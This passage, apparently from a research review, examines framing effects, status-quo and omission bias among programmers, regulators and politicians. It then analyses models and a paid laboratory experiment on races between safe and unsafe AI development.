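The interval runs from about 6 to 34 percentage points. This is good evidence that the wording mattered, but it leaves the size of the effect very uncertain.

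Most developers chose to cut features under either wording, whereas the 1992 formulas predict that people will cut features under gain wording and simplify under loss wording. Under gain wording, the formulas give cutting features a value of 1.8 and simplifying, which is the gamble, a value of 1.6. Under loss wording, the values are −7.6 and −6.1. Choices shifted in the direction the theory predicts, but 69% of the developers who read the loss wording still cut features.

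If loss wording never makes anyone more cautious, the developers can be divided into three groups: 11% who would gamble under either wording, 69% who would gamble under neither, and 20% whose choice depends on the wording. The experiment cannot confirm that assumption because each developer saw only one version. DeKay warns against assuming that a difference between groups also describes individuals.

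Only 21% of participants gambled overall, and Graf-Vlachy concludes that software engineers are highly risk-averse. This conclusion is harder to accept than the framing effect. Cutting non-essential features is a common way to rescue a late project, and a developer might refuse to touch the architecture for reasons unrelated to risk. Those reasons applied equally to both groups, so they could explain why few participants gambled but not why the two wordings produced different results.

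The low response rate also limits what the results show about developers in general. Graf-Vlachy emailed 1,555 people who had contributed code to 29 of the Apache foundation's open-source projects. The emails reached 1,390 people, of whom 194 started the survey and 124 (8.9% of those reached) finished it. Some replied that they suspected a scam. People who finish such a survey may differ from other developers, so the 11% and 31% who chose the gamble may not hold for the whole profession. The comparison between the wordings is safer, because Graf-Vlachy randomly assigned them to participants. It would be in doubt if one wording had driven more people away, but the final groups of 63 and 61 give no sign of that.

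The developers also had nothing at stake in their answers, because Graf-Vlachy promised a $2 donation to the World Food Programme for each completed survey, whatever the answers were. In a real project, a developer who gambled and failed would have to explain a six-week delay to a manager or a customer. But real money does not necessarily remove the framing effect. In a 2002 experiment, Kühberger and colleagues varied both the size of the payoffs and whether they were real, and found the usual effect only with the larger payoffs. Even those were very small compared with the cost of a late software project.

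Mandel's objection applies here too. "You will recover 2 weeks" could mean at least 2 weeks. Developers also have good reason to read "a delay of 4 weeks" as a minimum, since software projects often finish later than planned. The study described all the possible outcomes only for the gamble. Graf-Vlachy did not ask his participants how they understood the numbers, so some of the 20-point difference may be a sensible response to a vague estimate.

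He did ask about their programming experience and gave them a short personality questionnaire. Experience did not predict who gambled, and neither did any of the five personality traits once he had corrected for the number of tests. But he did not report testing whether experienced developers are less sensitive to wording, which would matter more for predicting how senior staff at an AI company would respond.

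### Students with a late assignment

In *Sometimes You Just Gotta Risk It for the Biscuit*, Leinonen and Denny (2024) gave a similar problem to 853 of the 889 students on a first-year programming course in New Zealand. The students imagined handing in a project six days late and losing 10% of the marks for each day. Starting from scratch would recover two days. Modifying the existing program had a one-third chance of recovering all six days and a two-thirds chance of recovering none.

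Under gain wording, 190 of 381 students (49.9%) took the gamble, compared with 290 of 472 (61.4%) under loss wording. The difference is 11.6 percentage points (*p* = 0.0007), with an interval of about 5 to 18 points by the same formula as before. This interval overlaps with the one for the open-source developers, so the two results are compatible, though the students' result is more precise.

The two groups of students were rather uneven for a random split. That could be a warning sign if many students had dropped out of one group, but only 36 enrolled students did not take part. Even if all 36 had been in the gain group and had gambled, the share of gamblers in that group would have risen only to 54%.

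Leinonen and Denny's version is also less open to Mandel's objection, because it printed the submission date next to the number of days recovered or lost, and a date is hard to read as a minimum. Students who read that a new start would "recover 2 days" and students who read that it meant "a delay of 4 days" both learned that they would submit on the 14th. The remaining effect of about 12 points is close to the 10 points that DeKay found with complete descriptions. This is probably the best evidence that wording can matter to programmers even when the outcome is clear, although the participants were beginners.

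Leinonen and Denny were surprised that students took more risk than professionals. Overall, 56% of the students gambled, compared with 21% of Graf-Vlachy's developers. Either experience or the change of scenario might explain the difference. The students' "safe" option was to throw away their work and start again, which many people would find neither safe nor attractive. In a sample of 100 explanations that Leinonen and Denny read, 46 concerned the student's willingness to take risks and 37 involved some strategic calculation. Students with better test scores gambled slightly more often.

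### Choosing what goes into a release

Fogelström, Barney and colleagues (2009), in *When Product Managers Gamble with Requirements*, studied a decision that looks more like setting a safety budget. Before each release, a software company has to choose which requirements to work on. Some are commercial, such as a feature a customer has requested, and others concern internal quality, such as making the code easier to maintain. The researchers expected people to treat commercial requirements as gains and avoid risk, and to take more risk with internal quality requirements. They found this pattern in their experiment.

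In Graf-Vlachy's account of what appears to be the same experiment, the participants were students, who took more risk when the requirements were expressed as costs than when they were expressed as revenue. In a related thesis, *Perspectives on Software and their Priorities*, Barney (2009) concludes from an academic experiment that people will prefer functionality over software quality. If that is right, safety work may be at the same disadvantage as internal quality, because customers rarely notice either until something goes wrong.

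But a customer's feature and a cleaner program are different outcomes, so the experiment did not just describe one outcome in two ways. A manager might reasonably accept more risk with one than with the other. Preferring features can also be good business. Another thesis, *Understanding and supporting requirements engineering decisions in market-driven software product development*, combined an academic experiment with an industrial case study, and both found a preference for commercial requirements over innovations. In a real company, that preference could come from biased judgement or from knowing which requirements customers will pay for.

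### From deadlines to AI safety

No published experiment on gain and loss wording appears to have examined AI safety spending, and there is little research even on ordinary software. Graf-Vlachy cites a literature survey on biases in software engineering that found only three studies of framing. He says these either covered framing briefly or used descriptions that differed in content, for example by calling the same desired properties "requirements" in one version and "ideas" in the other.

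The nearest AI equivalent of his scenario is a team that is six weeks late with a model and can either drop a feature or try a quicker way of running its safety tests, which may fail and force the team to repeat them. If the project manager talks about how late the release will be rather than how much time the team can recover, a few more engineers might favour the quicker tests. This prediction goes only a little beyond the existing evidence, as long as only time is at risk.

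These findings are harder to extend to a decision in which the developer must give up time or money for safety and other people suffer if it is inadequate. Graf-Vlachy's developers risked only a delay to their own project. In the disease problem, strangers' lives were at stake, but the participants gave up nothing to save them. Neither experiment shows how framing affects people who must give up their own time or money to protect strangers. Changing what is at stake does not seem to remove the framing effect, since DeKay found it for human lives, crops, money and animals, but he did not vary who had to give something up.

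The probabilities differ too, since both groups of programmers faced a two-thirds chance that the gamble would fail. Kühberger and colleagues' 1999 meta-analysis of framing experiments did not find the reversal that the 1992 formulas predict at low probabilities. But most framing experiments use chances of one third and two thirds, so they are a poor guide to how developers would respond to a 4% chance of serious damage.

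Companies also rarely limit their engineers to two options. A team that disliked both options in Graf-Vlachy's experiment could ask for a later deadline, or spend a day testing whether the simpler architecture would work. Graf-Vlachy recommends that developers restate a choice in other terms before making it, though he did not test whether this helps.

Graf-Vlachy also suggests that managers could deliberately use framing to make developers take more or less risk. But the information-leakage objection is stronger at work than in his experiment, where participants were randomly assigned a version to read. An engineer who takes a risk because a manager keeps mentioning the four-week delay may have correctly inferred that the manager wants to avoid the delay.

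## Experiments with regulators and elected officials

Regulators and politicians often decide whether other people will be exposed to a risk. Researchers have run experiments like the disease problem with telecoms and energy officials, members of parliament, local politicians and public employees. These experiments can show whether experience with public decisions protects people from framing effects and related errors, but none concerned AI, so they provide only indirect evidence about decisions to approve AI.

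### Polish regulators and the reflection effect

Szkudlarek (2025), in *Implications of behavioural economics for public regulation*, tested 107 officials at Poland's telecoms regulator, 157 at its energy regulator and 102 people with no professional connection to regulation. Everyone made two hypothetical decisions. The first was between a guaranteed benefit for consumers and an even chance of twice that benefit or nothing. The second was the same choice with losses instead of benefits.

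| | Telecoms officials | Energy officials | Non-officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the sure gain | 78.5% | 84.7% | 69.6% |
| Gambled on the loss | 74.8% | 75.2% | 79.4% |
| Did both | 57.9% | 63.7% | 54.9% |
| Would do both if the choices were unrelated | 58.7% | 63.7% | 55.3% |

Each group as a whole showed the reflection effect. Consumers gained in one decision and lost in the other, so the experiment did not test equivalency framing.

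The share who did both is almost exactly the product of the first two rows (for telecoms officials, 0.785 × 0.748 = 0.587), as expected if the two choices were unrelated. Among telecoms officials, about 74% of those who took the sure gain gambled on the loss, as did about 78% of those who gambled on the gain. Knowing an official's first choice therefore barely helps predict the second. The results show how each group leaned on each question, but very little about whether an individual's attitude to risk depends on facing a gain or a loss.

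Officials were about as willing as other people to gamble when facing losses. They were somewhat more likely to choose the sure gain, and a test comparing telecoms officials, energy officials and non-officials showed a difference in that choice (*p* = 0.015). Szkudlarek attributes the difference to the telecoms officials, but the energy officials differed more from the non-officials, so this may be a mistake.

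The clearest difference in attitudes to risk came from a choice between two gambles. Each gave an even chance of a benefit or a cost, but the amounts in one were half those in the other. The smaller gamble attracted 69.2% of telecoms officials and 78.3% of energy officials, compared with 47.1% of non-officials. Loss aversion would produce the officials' caution, but so would a sensible view that public officials should not take large gambles with other people's money. Both gambles had the same expected value, so neither choice was a mistake by that standard.

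### The disease problem in parliament

Politicians respond to wording even when the outcomes stay the same. Sheffer et al. (2017) compared members of parliament (MPs) in Belgium, Canada and Israel with citizens of the same countries. In the disease problem, an estimated 41% of MPs chose the gamble when the outcomes were worded as gains, and 80% when they were worded as losses. For citizens, the estimates were 36% and 71%. These figures come from the study's supplement, *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”*.

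The wording therefore moved MPs by 39 percentage points and citizens by 35. With only 154 MPs, each of their figures could be off by about ten points, so the four-point difference between the groups means little. The result still makes it very unlikely that MPs are immune to framing.

In *Accountability, Framing Effects, and Risk-Seeking by Elected Representatives*, Sheffer and Loewen (2019) used a modified disease problem and found a framing effect among 440 serving local politicians in the United States. In *Prospect Theory Goes Public*, Bellé, Cantarelli and Belardinelli (2018) ran ten randomised experiments with 600 Italian public workers. The first five tested the framing of outcomes, and this framing influenced decisions about both policy and management.

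The American experiment also tested accountability. Some politicians read a prompt emphasizing that the decision was public and could have electoral consequences. The prompt made them more willing to take risks, but only if they wanted to run for re-election. Politicians who plan to run again may differ from their colleagues in other ways, such as age or ambition, so concern about votes is only one possible explanation.

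The MPs did not show the same pattern. Their estimated share of gamblers was 60% with low accountability and 54% with high accountability, a difference that could easily be chance. Among Belgian MPs the share fell from 65% to 45%, while among Canadians it rose from 52% to 68%, and neither change was statistically reliable. The American result is not enough to conclude that public scrutiny makes politicians reckless, nor is the Belgian result enough to conclude that it makes them careful.

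In survey experiments with national politicians in the United Kingdom, Canada and South Africa, Weinberg found a reflection effect whose strength depended on how much the politicians felt the public trusted or distrusted them.

### Does expertise help?

Kuehnhanss, Heyndels and Hilken (2015), in *Choice in politics*, tested whether a change of wording affects specialists' choices. The 127 participants were students and professionals, few of whom were public officials. The researchers counted participants as highly qualified if they had at least five years of university study and some work experience. Each person read three economic problems built like the disease problem, about a bailout for a European Union country, a trade agreement, and the jobs at risk from opening an industry to competition. The table gives the share who chose the sure option under gain wording and then under loss wording.

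| | Highly qualified (59 people) | Others (68 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Bailout | 77%, then 25% | 73%, then 45% |
| Trade | 77%, then 41% | 63%, then 59% |
| Employment | 70%, then 59% | 85%, then 46% |

Loss wording reduced the appeal of the sure option in every case. It had more effect on the highly qualified group in the bailout and trade problems, and less in the employment problem. So few people read each version that these differences may be due to chance. An assignment error also left the groups uneven, with as few as 40 people reading one wording and 87 the other.

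Kuehnhanss and colleagues conclude that expertise may not help people choose better when the options are framed differently. That conclusion is fair but limited, because a degree and a job are weak measures of expertise. Someone who has spent ten years assessing bailouts might do better than this group.

The same participants also answered a question about trading inflation against jobs, with no gamble involved. Some saw employment rates of 90% or 95%, and others saw the equivalent unemployment rates of 10% or 5%. An earlier American experiment had found that the unemployment wording made people more willing to accept inflation in return for jobs. In this experiment, 44% chose the option with more jobs under the employment wording and 53% under the unemployment wording, but the sample was too small for that difference to be reliable. A safety report can similarly describe the same filter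 as one that "blocks 95%" or "misses 5%" of harmful requests. The evidence that wording affects officials is therefore stronger for choices between a sure thing and a gamble than for a single figure in such a report.

### Choosing on behalf of others

A regulator who approves an AI system will rarely be the person it harms. Some psychologists expect this distance to reduce framing effects, because people may feel less emotion when deciding for others. In *(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing*, Mayiwar (2025) tested this idea in four preregistered experiments with 1,337 people in Norway. The participants were financial advisers at a trade union, leaders in a local government organisation, leaders at a hospital, and a general sample of employees and managers.

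The problems suited the participants' work. Advisers considered a pension investment, the two groups of leaders considered layoffs, and the general sample considered a salary negotiation. Mayiwar randomly assigned each person to choose either for themselves or for a client or colleague. Everyone answered both a gain-worded and a loss-worded version of their problem, in random order, on a scale from 1 (strongly prefer the safe option) to 9 (strongly prefer the risky one).

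Loss wording raised the average answer in all four experiments, but never by much:

| | Gain wording | Loss wording |
|---|---|---|
| Financial advisers | 3.16 | 3.48 |
| Local government leaders | 4.3 | 4.7 |
| Hospital leaders | 4.11 | 4.44 |
| General sample | 3.28 | 3.61 |

These differences are about 0.15 to 0.18 standard deviations, far below the 0.60 that the Many Labs project found for the disease problem. On average, people preferred the safe option under either wording. The effect may be small partly because people saw both versions and could notice that the second repeated the first. Officials who read a developer's description and then a critic's description of the same figures might show an equally small effect. A supplementary analysis by Mayiwar, which compared how well the data fitted an effect and no effect, found only weak evidence either way in each experiment, so the consistency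 of the four results is stronger evidence than any single result.

Choosing for someone else made no consistent difference to risk-taking or to the framing effect. In an unplanned analysis, the financial advisers picked the risky option less often for clients than for themselves, but the other three groups did not. So far, there is little reason to think that deciding for strangers protects regulators from framing effects. However, as in the experiments with programmers, nobody had to give up anything of their own to protect another person.

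### When citizens take more risk for gains

Not all results from experiments on public services fit prospect theory. In *Prospect theory and public service outcomes*, Baekgaard (2017) asked 1,395 Danes to choose between two reforms that would merge small schools into larger ones. One reform had a known outcome, and the other was a gamble on either exam results or spending. Baekgaard also ran two further experiments with 1,680 Americans recruited online.

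In one version, the first reform would lower the pass rate from 90% to 88%, and the second had a one-third chance of lowering it to 84% and a two-thirds chance of leaving it unchanged. In another version, the first reform would raise it to 92%, and the second had a one-third chance of raising it to 96%. The expected change was two percentage points in every case.

By the 1992 formulas, people should narrowly prefer the gamble when the pass rate may fall (−3.8 against −4.1) and the certain reform when it may rise (1.8 against 1.6). Baekgaard found that citizens in both countries mostly preferred the certain reform, but were more willing to take a risk when the reform could bring gains than when it could bring losses, which is the opposite of the predicted difference.

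Baekgaard suggests that the reversal may occur because people cannot easily replace a public service once it gets worse. Earlier research found a similar reversal with time, which is harder to make up than money. Respondents may also have been weighing several results at once. Each reform changed school spending too, so a worse pass rate might have come with a promise of lower costs. The formulas above account only for the pass rate.

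This finding is compatible with the experiments with MPs, since a rising pass rate and a falling one are different outcomes, but it is a reason not to treat the Polish regulators' choices as a general rule. The public might accept an AI tool with uncertain effects in schools more readily if it is presented as a chance to improve good results than as a way to avoid worse ones. The participants were citizens, so it is unknown whether officials would feel the same.

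### Keeping things as they are

A general preference for the status quo would make approval of a new system less likely. Szkudlarek asked participants to choose between making a decision with unknown odds and making no decision. Of the telecoms officials, 55.1% chose no decision, compared with 35.0% of energy officials and 16.7% of non-officials.

Dislike of ambiguity cannot easily explain the differences between groups. In another question, Szkudlarek offered a choice between known and unknown odds, and 87% to 89% of each group preferred the known odds. The officials were no more averse to ambiguity than the other groups, but they were much more inclined to do nothing. They may have learned at work that doing nothing is usually safe for them, or cautious people may be more likely to take such jobs. The 20-point gap between the two regulators suggests that the particular office also matters.

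An official who declines to act on unknown odds may also be right, so a better test is to change which option is the status quo, as the study of MPs did. The MPs chose between an economic plan with 3% growth and a 3% deficit and one with 5% growth and a 5% deficit. Some were told that the first plan was already in place, and others that the second was.

When the 3% plan was the status quo, 69% of MPs chose it. When the 5% plan was the status quo, only 34% chose the 3% plan and the other 66% chose the 5% plan. Calling a plan the status quo raised its support by about 35 percentage points among MPs and about 28 points among citizens. The growth and deficit figures were the same each time, though an MP could reasonably think that a plan already in place was less likely to go wrong.

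That defence is weaker when the existing arrangement is clearly worse. In two of their experiments, Bellé and colleagues found that public employees were more likely to keep an inferior status quo as the number of better alternatives increased. If AI regulators behave the same way, they could be less likely to replace a poor testing regime when offered five better ones than when offered only one.

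Officials may also persist with a failing programme to justify money they have already spent. Researchers asked MPs from the same parliaments and citizens about a $500 million loan scheme that had fallen short by either $50 million or $200 million. The department running it wanted another $100 million. Among MPs, 84% voted to continue, compared with 71% of citizens.

This is poor evidence that past spending misled the MPs. The department predicted that the extra money would be repaid in full and would also recover the shortfall, so anyone who trusted the department should have voted yes. The larger shortfall did not increase support, although one would expect it to if MPs were trying to rescue what they had already spent. MPs may have more faith in departmental forecasts than other people do. Similar faith in a developer's promise to fix a troubled system could itself be a problem for an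 AI regulator.

### Confidence and irrelevant options

Szkudlarek also asked participants to rate their own knowledge of regulation and then tested it. He called people overconfident if they rated themselves above average but gave incorrect answers. By this measure, 44.9% of telecoms officials and 23.6% of energy officials were overconfident. None of the non-officials were, because none rated themselves above average.

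Comparing officials within each office is more informative than comparing them with non-officials, because a regulator who claims to know more than average about regulation is probably correct, depending on whom they have in mind. Within each office, the confident officials did know more than their colleagues, but most of them still made mistakes. About 81% of the telecoms officials who rated themselves above average gave incorrect answers, compared with nearly all of their less confident colleagues. At the energy office, the figures were about 61% and 80%.

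For AI, the risk is that an official who is sure a safety report is adequate might not ask an outside expert to check it. The Polish experiment offers no direct evidence on this because none of its participants had to decide whether to seek advice.

Szkudlarek also tested the effect of decoys, though he describes the test as anchoring. A decoy is an option that makes a similar but better option look attractive by comparison. Participants chose between the same kinds of regulatory decision in two situations, each of which also displayed options they could not select. Choices changed between the two situations for 75.7% of telecoms officials, 77.7% of energy officials and 70.6% of non-officials.

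These figures probably overstate the effect of the decoys. Szkudlarek counted every changed choice as an effect of the decoy, but someone who chose at random would change half the time. Bellé and colleagues also found that a decoy changed public employees' decisions.

Anchoring means giving too much weight to the first number seen. Bellé and colleagues found it among public employees setting standards for how quickly a service should respond. A developer could similarly anchor an AI regulator by proposing a limit before the regulator has worked out its own. If the developer suggests that a filter may miss 10% of dangerous requests, an official who would otherwise have chosen 1% might settle on 5%. This would be anchoring only if the 10% carried no useful information. If the developer knows what is technically possible, the official has a good reason to move towards its figure.

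Bellé and colleagues also found that public workers put more effort into activities that helped a higher percentage of the people concerned, even when the number helped was the same. An AI regulator with this bias might favour a safeguard that protects 900 of a small system's 1,000 users over one that protects 900 of a large system's 100,000 users.

### Omission bias and unequal blame

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal or greater harm caused by not acting. For example, a parent might refuse a vaccine that would kill five children in 100,000 even though the disease would kill ten. Omission bias differs from a preference for the status quo, because keeping things as they are sometimes requires action. In approval decisions, both usually favor refusal, since an official who refuses a new product avoids acting and leaves things unchanged.

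Officials also have a practical reason to prefer inaction. They are more likely to be blamed for approving a harmful product than for delaying a useful one, because the victims of a harmful product can often be identified and journalists can find out who signed the approval, while the people a delayed product would have helped usually never learn of it. An official who responds to this incentive may be reasoning well about their own career.

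Suppose, as an invented example, that a hospital wants to use an AI diagnostic system. The system would save 50 lives in its first year, but there is a 10% chance that a hidden fault would kill 200 people. The expected number of deaths is 20, so approval would save 30 lives on average. Three officials might nevertheless refuse it for different reasons:

- One expects full blame for any deaths but credit for only a fifth of the lives saved. For this official, approval brings an expected 20 units of blame and 10 of credit.
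- Another has no fear of blame but feels that a death caused by the system is three times as bad as one it could have prevented. The 20 expected deaths then count as 60, against 50 lives saved.
- A third simply doubts the estimate and thinks that the chance of a fault is 30%. Expected deaths would then be 60, and refusal would be correct.

The second official has a bias only if they would give up the threefold weighting after thinking about it. Many people believe on reflection that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one, and for them the refusal reflects their values.

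The experiments show that some regulators and politicians lean towards inaction or the status quo in hypothetical choices. Two further claims in this account are inferences: that the same people would refuse a useful AI system, and that they would do so because of omission bias or fear of blame. None of the experiments varied whether the same harm came from an act or an omission, or measured how much blame officials expected for each.

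The direction of the error also depends on the law. If a developer needs permission to release a system, doing nothing keeps it off the market, so omission bias could make officials too slow to approve a safe system. Under a rule like the one proposed in California, officials would have to act to halt a model that people were already using, so the same bias would favour leaving a dangerous model in use.

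Fear of blame may not push officials so clearly towards inaction when they can halt a model. Customers who lose a service know at once who took it away, while nobody can identify the people saved by the halt. But if officials ignore a written warning and a disaster follows, investigators can find it. An official might then fear blame for inaction more than blame for halting the model.

The American local politicians who took more risk after being reminded of their accountability may also have lacked a safe choice. In the disease problem, people may die under either programme, and only the gamble could save everyone. An official who can refuse an AI system usually has a safer way to avoid blame, so the same reminder might make them more cautious.

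## A laboratory race between safe and unsafe development

The programmers, officials and politicians in the experiments above had no competitor who could profit from their caution. AI companies have such competitors and often cite them to explain why they hurry. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paid pairs of people to race each other. In every round, players chose between a slow, safe step and a faster, riskier one. No other experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have paid people to trade safety against speed. Because the rules fix every payoff, anyone can calculate how much risk would earn a player the most money, and so how much of the risk-taking needs a bias to explain it.

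### Racing without any error of judgement

The experiment builds on mathematical models in which developers have good private reasons to take risks. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early example, describes *n* teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity.

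Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se*. But it also adds *ε* to the chance of disaster in the 1/*n* of races that it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

or at complete safety, if the formula gives more than 1. With *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and five teams each choose 0.2. The chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%.

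If each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, weaker teams take less care. With two teams and the same settings, a team with a capability of 0.8 chooses a safety level of 0.4, while one with a capability of 0.2 chooses 0.1. If all capabilities are public, the winner's safety level depends on its lead over the runner-up, so a close race is more dangerous. In both cases the chance of disaster is 67%, compared with 50% when no team knows any capability, including its own. None of these teams misjudges a probability or reacts to wording, so finding that people take more risks when they are weak or behind does not by itself show bias.

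*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race that lasts many rounds. Safe developers pay a small cost and advance one step per round. Unsafe developers avoid the cost and advance faster, but they may suffer a setback that destroys their earnings, and the chance of one grows with the share of rounds they play unsafely. Developers copy whoever is doing well. When the prize is large and close, and unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast, developers would collectively do better by being safe if the setback risk for constant unsafe play is above 33%. But copying leads them to safety only if that risk is above 78%. If the risk is between 33% and 78%, they all develop unsafely and do worse than if they had all been safe.

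In newer models too, dangerous races arise without anyone making a mistake. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. If the market is large enough, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. In the model from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), competing labs speed up when safety work becomes more effective, which cancels 26% to 34% of the reduction in risk.

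### The rules of the experiment

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online, and 340 finished. After passing a comprehension test, each person played a company racing one other company for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe 1.5 steps. After the fifth round and each later one, the race had a 20% chance of ending, so it lasted nine rounds on average.

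In each round, each player earned 1 unit if both chose Safe and 2 units if both chose Unsafe. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 units and the Safe player 0.6. The player who had gone further by the end won a prize of 100 units, worth £2. If they were level, they split the prize.

The winner could also suffer a setback, which took away everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Losers faced no setback and kept their round payments, however often they had played Unsafe.

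Here is an invented race under the 60% cap:

| Round | A's move | B's move | A earns | B earns | A's total steps | B's total steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe | Unsafe | 0.6 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Unsafe | Unsafe | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 3 | Unsafe | Safe | 2.4 | 0.6 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 4 | Safe | Safe | 1.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 5 | Unsafe | Safe | 2.4 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 6.0 |

If the race ends here, A wins. A played Unsafe in three of the five rounds, so the setback risk is 36%. A has a 64% chance of keeping 108.4 units and otherwise gets nothing, so its expected payoff is 69.4 units. B keeps 6.6. If A had played Safe in the last round, the players would have tied, and A's expected payoff would have been only 43.3.

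The next table shows what a player earns on average by making the same move all the way through:

| | 10% cap | 60% cap | 90% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe against a Safe rival | 59.0 | 59.0 | 59.0 |
| Unsafe against a Safe rival | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Safe against an Unsafe rival | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Unsafe against an Unsafe rival | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |

Under the 10% cap, a player earns more by choosing Unsafe whatever the rival does, and two Unsafe players earn slightly more than two Safe ones. Under the higher caps, a player earns more by matching the rival's choice. Two Safe players earn far more than two Unsafe ones, but a player who stays Safe against an Unsafe rival earns almost nothing.

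### A higher risk that changed nothing

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play Unsafe less often under the 90% cap than under the 60% cap. Instead, players chose it about equally often from the second round on, an average of 55.8% of the time under the 60% cap and 56.4% under the 90% cap. The difference is 0.03 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly a quarter of a standard deviation either way, so the experiment could have missed a small effect but probably not a large one.

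This indifference is the closest the results come to showing a bias. A winner who had played Unsafe 56% of the time would keep the money with a probability of 66% under the lower cap and 49% under the higher one. Probability weighting could explain part of the indifference, since the 1992 formulas turn those probabilities into weights of 51% and 42%, which cuts the gap by about half. Each player also saw only one cap and may have thought of it simply as a high risk.

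The groups weren't strictly comparable, though. Fernández Domingos and Han ran the 60% group in June and July 2024 and the 90% group between August and October. South Africans made up 23% of the first group and 43% of the second. If the later recruits were more willing to take risks, that difference could have hidden a real effect of the cap.

A second prediction, that people more willing to take risks would play Unsafe more often, also failed. Before the race, everyone chose one of six gambles, which ranged from a sure 28 units to an even chance of 2 or 70. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up co-written by both of the original researchers, reports a correlation of −0.015 between choosing a riskier gamble and playing Unsafe, which is practically zero. A single choice between gambles is a crude measure of someone's attitude to risk, but this result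 doesn't support the idea that races become reckless because the people in them are risk-takers.

Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group after seeing that the first two groups behaved alike. Its members played Unsafe 64.0% of the time, reliably more than the other groups in a direct comparison. (One figure caption in the article reverses the direction, but the averages are clear.) This fits the payoffs, since Unsafe is the better choice under a 10% cap. However, about 69% of the new group were South African, and the difference was no longer statistically reliable in regressions that controlled for nationality and other characteristics.

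### Copying the rival

Neither prediction was supported, so Fernández Domingos and Han ran exploratory analyses of 2,888 decisions by 338 players. The clearest pattern was that people played Unsafe more often when their rival had just done so. In the fullest regression, the coefficient was 0.607 (*p* = 0.002), which multiplies the odds of an Unsafe move by about 1.8. For a player who was roughly level and had just played Safe, that would raise a 50% chance of playing Unsafe to 65%.

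The estimated size of this effect depends on the method. In a regression that allows each pair its own baseline level of Unsafe play, the coefficient falls to 0.282 (*p* = 0.057), so some of the apparent copying may come from pairs in which both players preferred Unsafe anyway. But the adjustment may also remove real copying, because two players who imitate each other end up with similar records.

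Copying is sensible in this game because, under the 60% and 90% caps, a player who expects the rival to repeat a move, Safe or Unsafe, does better by matching it. The effect shows that one player's risk-taking can spread to another, but it doesn't show that either has made an error. Caution can spread too. In its account of the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, the Harris School of Public Policy explains that a firm that convincingly commits to going slower should lead its competitors to slow down.

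People who chose Unsafe in the first round were also more likely to choose it in later rounds. However, the coefficient fell from 0.291 in the simplest regression to 0.217 in the fullest, where it was no longer statistically significant at the 5% level.

To interpret these patterns, Fernández Domingos and Han built a model with four strategies. Always Safe and Always Unsafe never change their move. Conditionally Safe opens with Safe, Conditionally Antisocial Safe opens with Unsafe, and both then copy the rival's last move. In a simulated population of 100, players gradually switch to the strategies that earn more and occasionally change strategy at random.

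Always Safe does badly in this population under every cap. A rival who plays Unsafe once and Safe from then on finishes half a step ahead and takes the whole prize. In a nine-round race under the 90% cap, that single Unsafe move carries a setback risk of only 10%. Conditionally Safe becomes the best strategy under the 90% cap. Against a rival who is always Unsafe, it stays half a step behind for the whole race, never risks a setback, and earns 16.6 units on average, compared with 6.8 for playing Unsafe from the start.

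Pham and colleagues report that when the simulated players strongly favour higher earnings, the model predicts Unsafe play in 99.2%, 98.0% and 1.9% of moves under the three caps. Real people played Unsafe in between 56% and 64% of moves in every group. Fernández Domingos and Han get a closer fit by making the simulated players nearly indifferent to earnings. With their best-fitting value, a player who meets someone earning 10 units more has a 52.5% chance of switching to that person's strategy.

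A population that picked among the four strategies at random would play Unsafe half the time, since each strategy has a mirror image with Safe and Unsafe swapped. The fitted model starts near that figure and the payoffs shift it slightly, so its closeness to the data is not surprising. The model shows that conditional strategies could produce the observed pattern, but it adds little evidence that people used them. It also cannot test the claim in the article's title, because none of its strategies depends on who is ahead.

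### The evidence on falling behind

That claim depends on how the chance of an Unsafe move changes with a player's lead. In the fullest regression, the coefficient for each step of lead is −0.296 (*p* = 0.048), so players who were further behind played Unsafe more often. If the regression leaves out the first-round choice, the coefficient is −0.238 and could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.113).

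Both figures apply only when the two players have just played Safe. Adding the regression's other terms gives the effect of a one-step lead after each combination of moves:

| Last round | Effect of a one-step lead on the log-odds of Unsafe |
|---|---|
| Both played Safe | −0.296 |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | −0.078 |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | +0.170 |
| Both played Unsafe | +0.205 |

After a player's own Unsafe move, the sign reverses, and players who were ahead were more inclined to play Unsafe again. Players chose Safe only about 42% of the time, so only a minority of rounds followed one in which both players had played Safe. Simpler regressions that estimate one effect for all situations give slightly positive coefficients of 0.106 and 0.065, but neither is reliable. Winners also played Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers.

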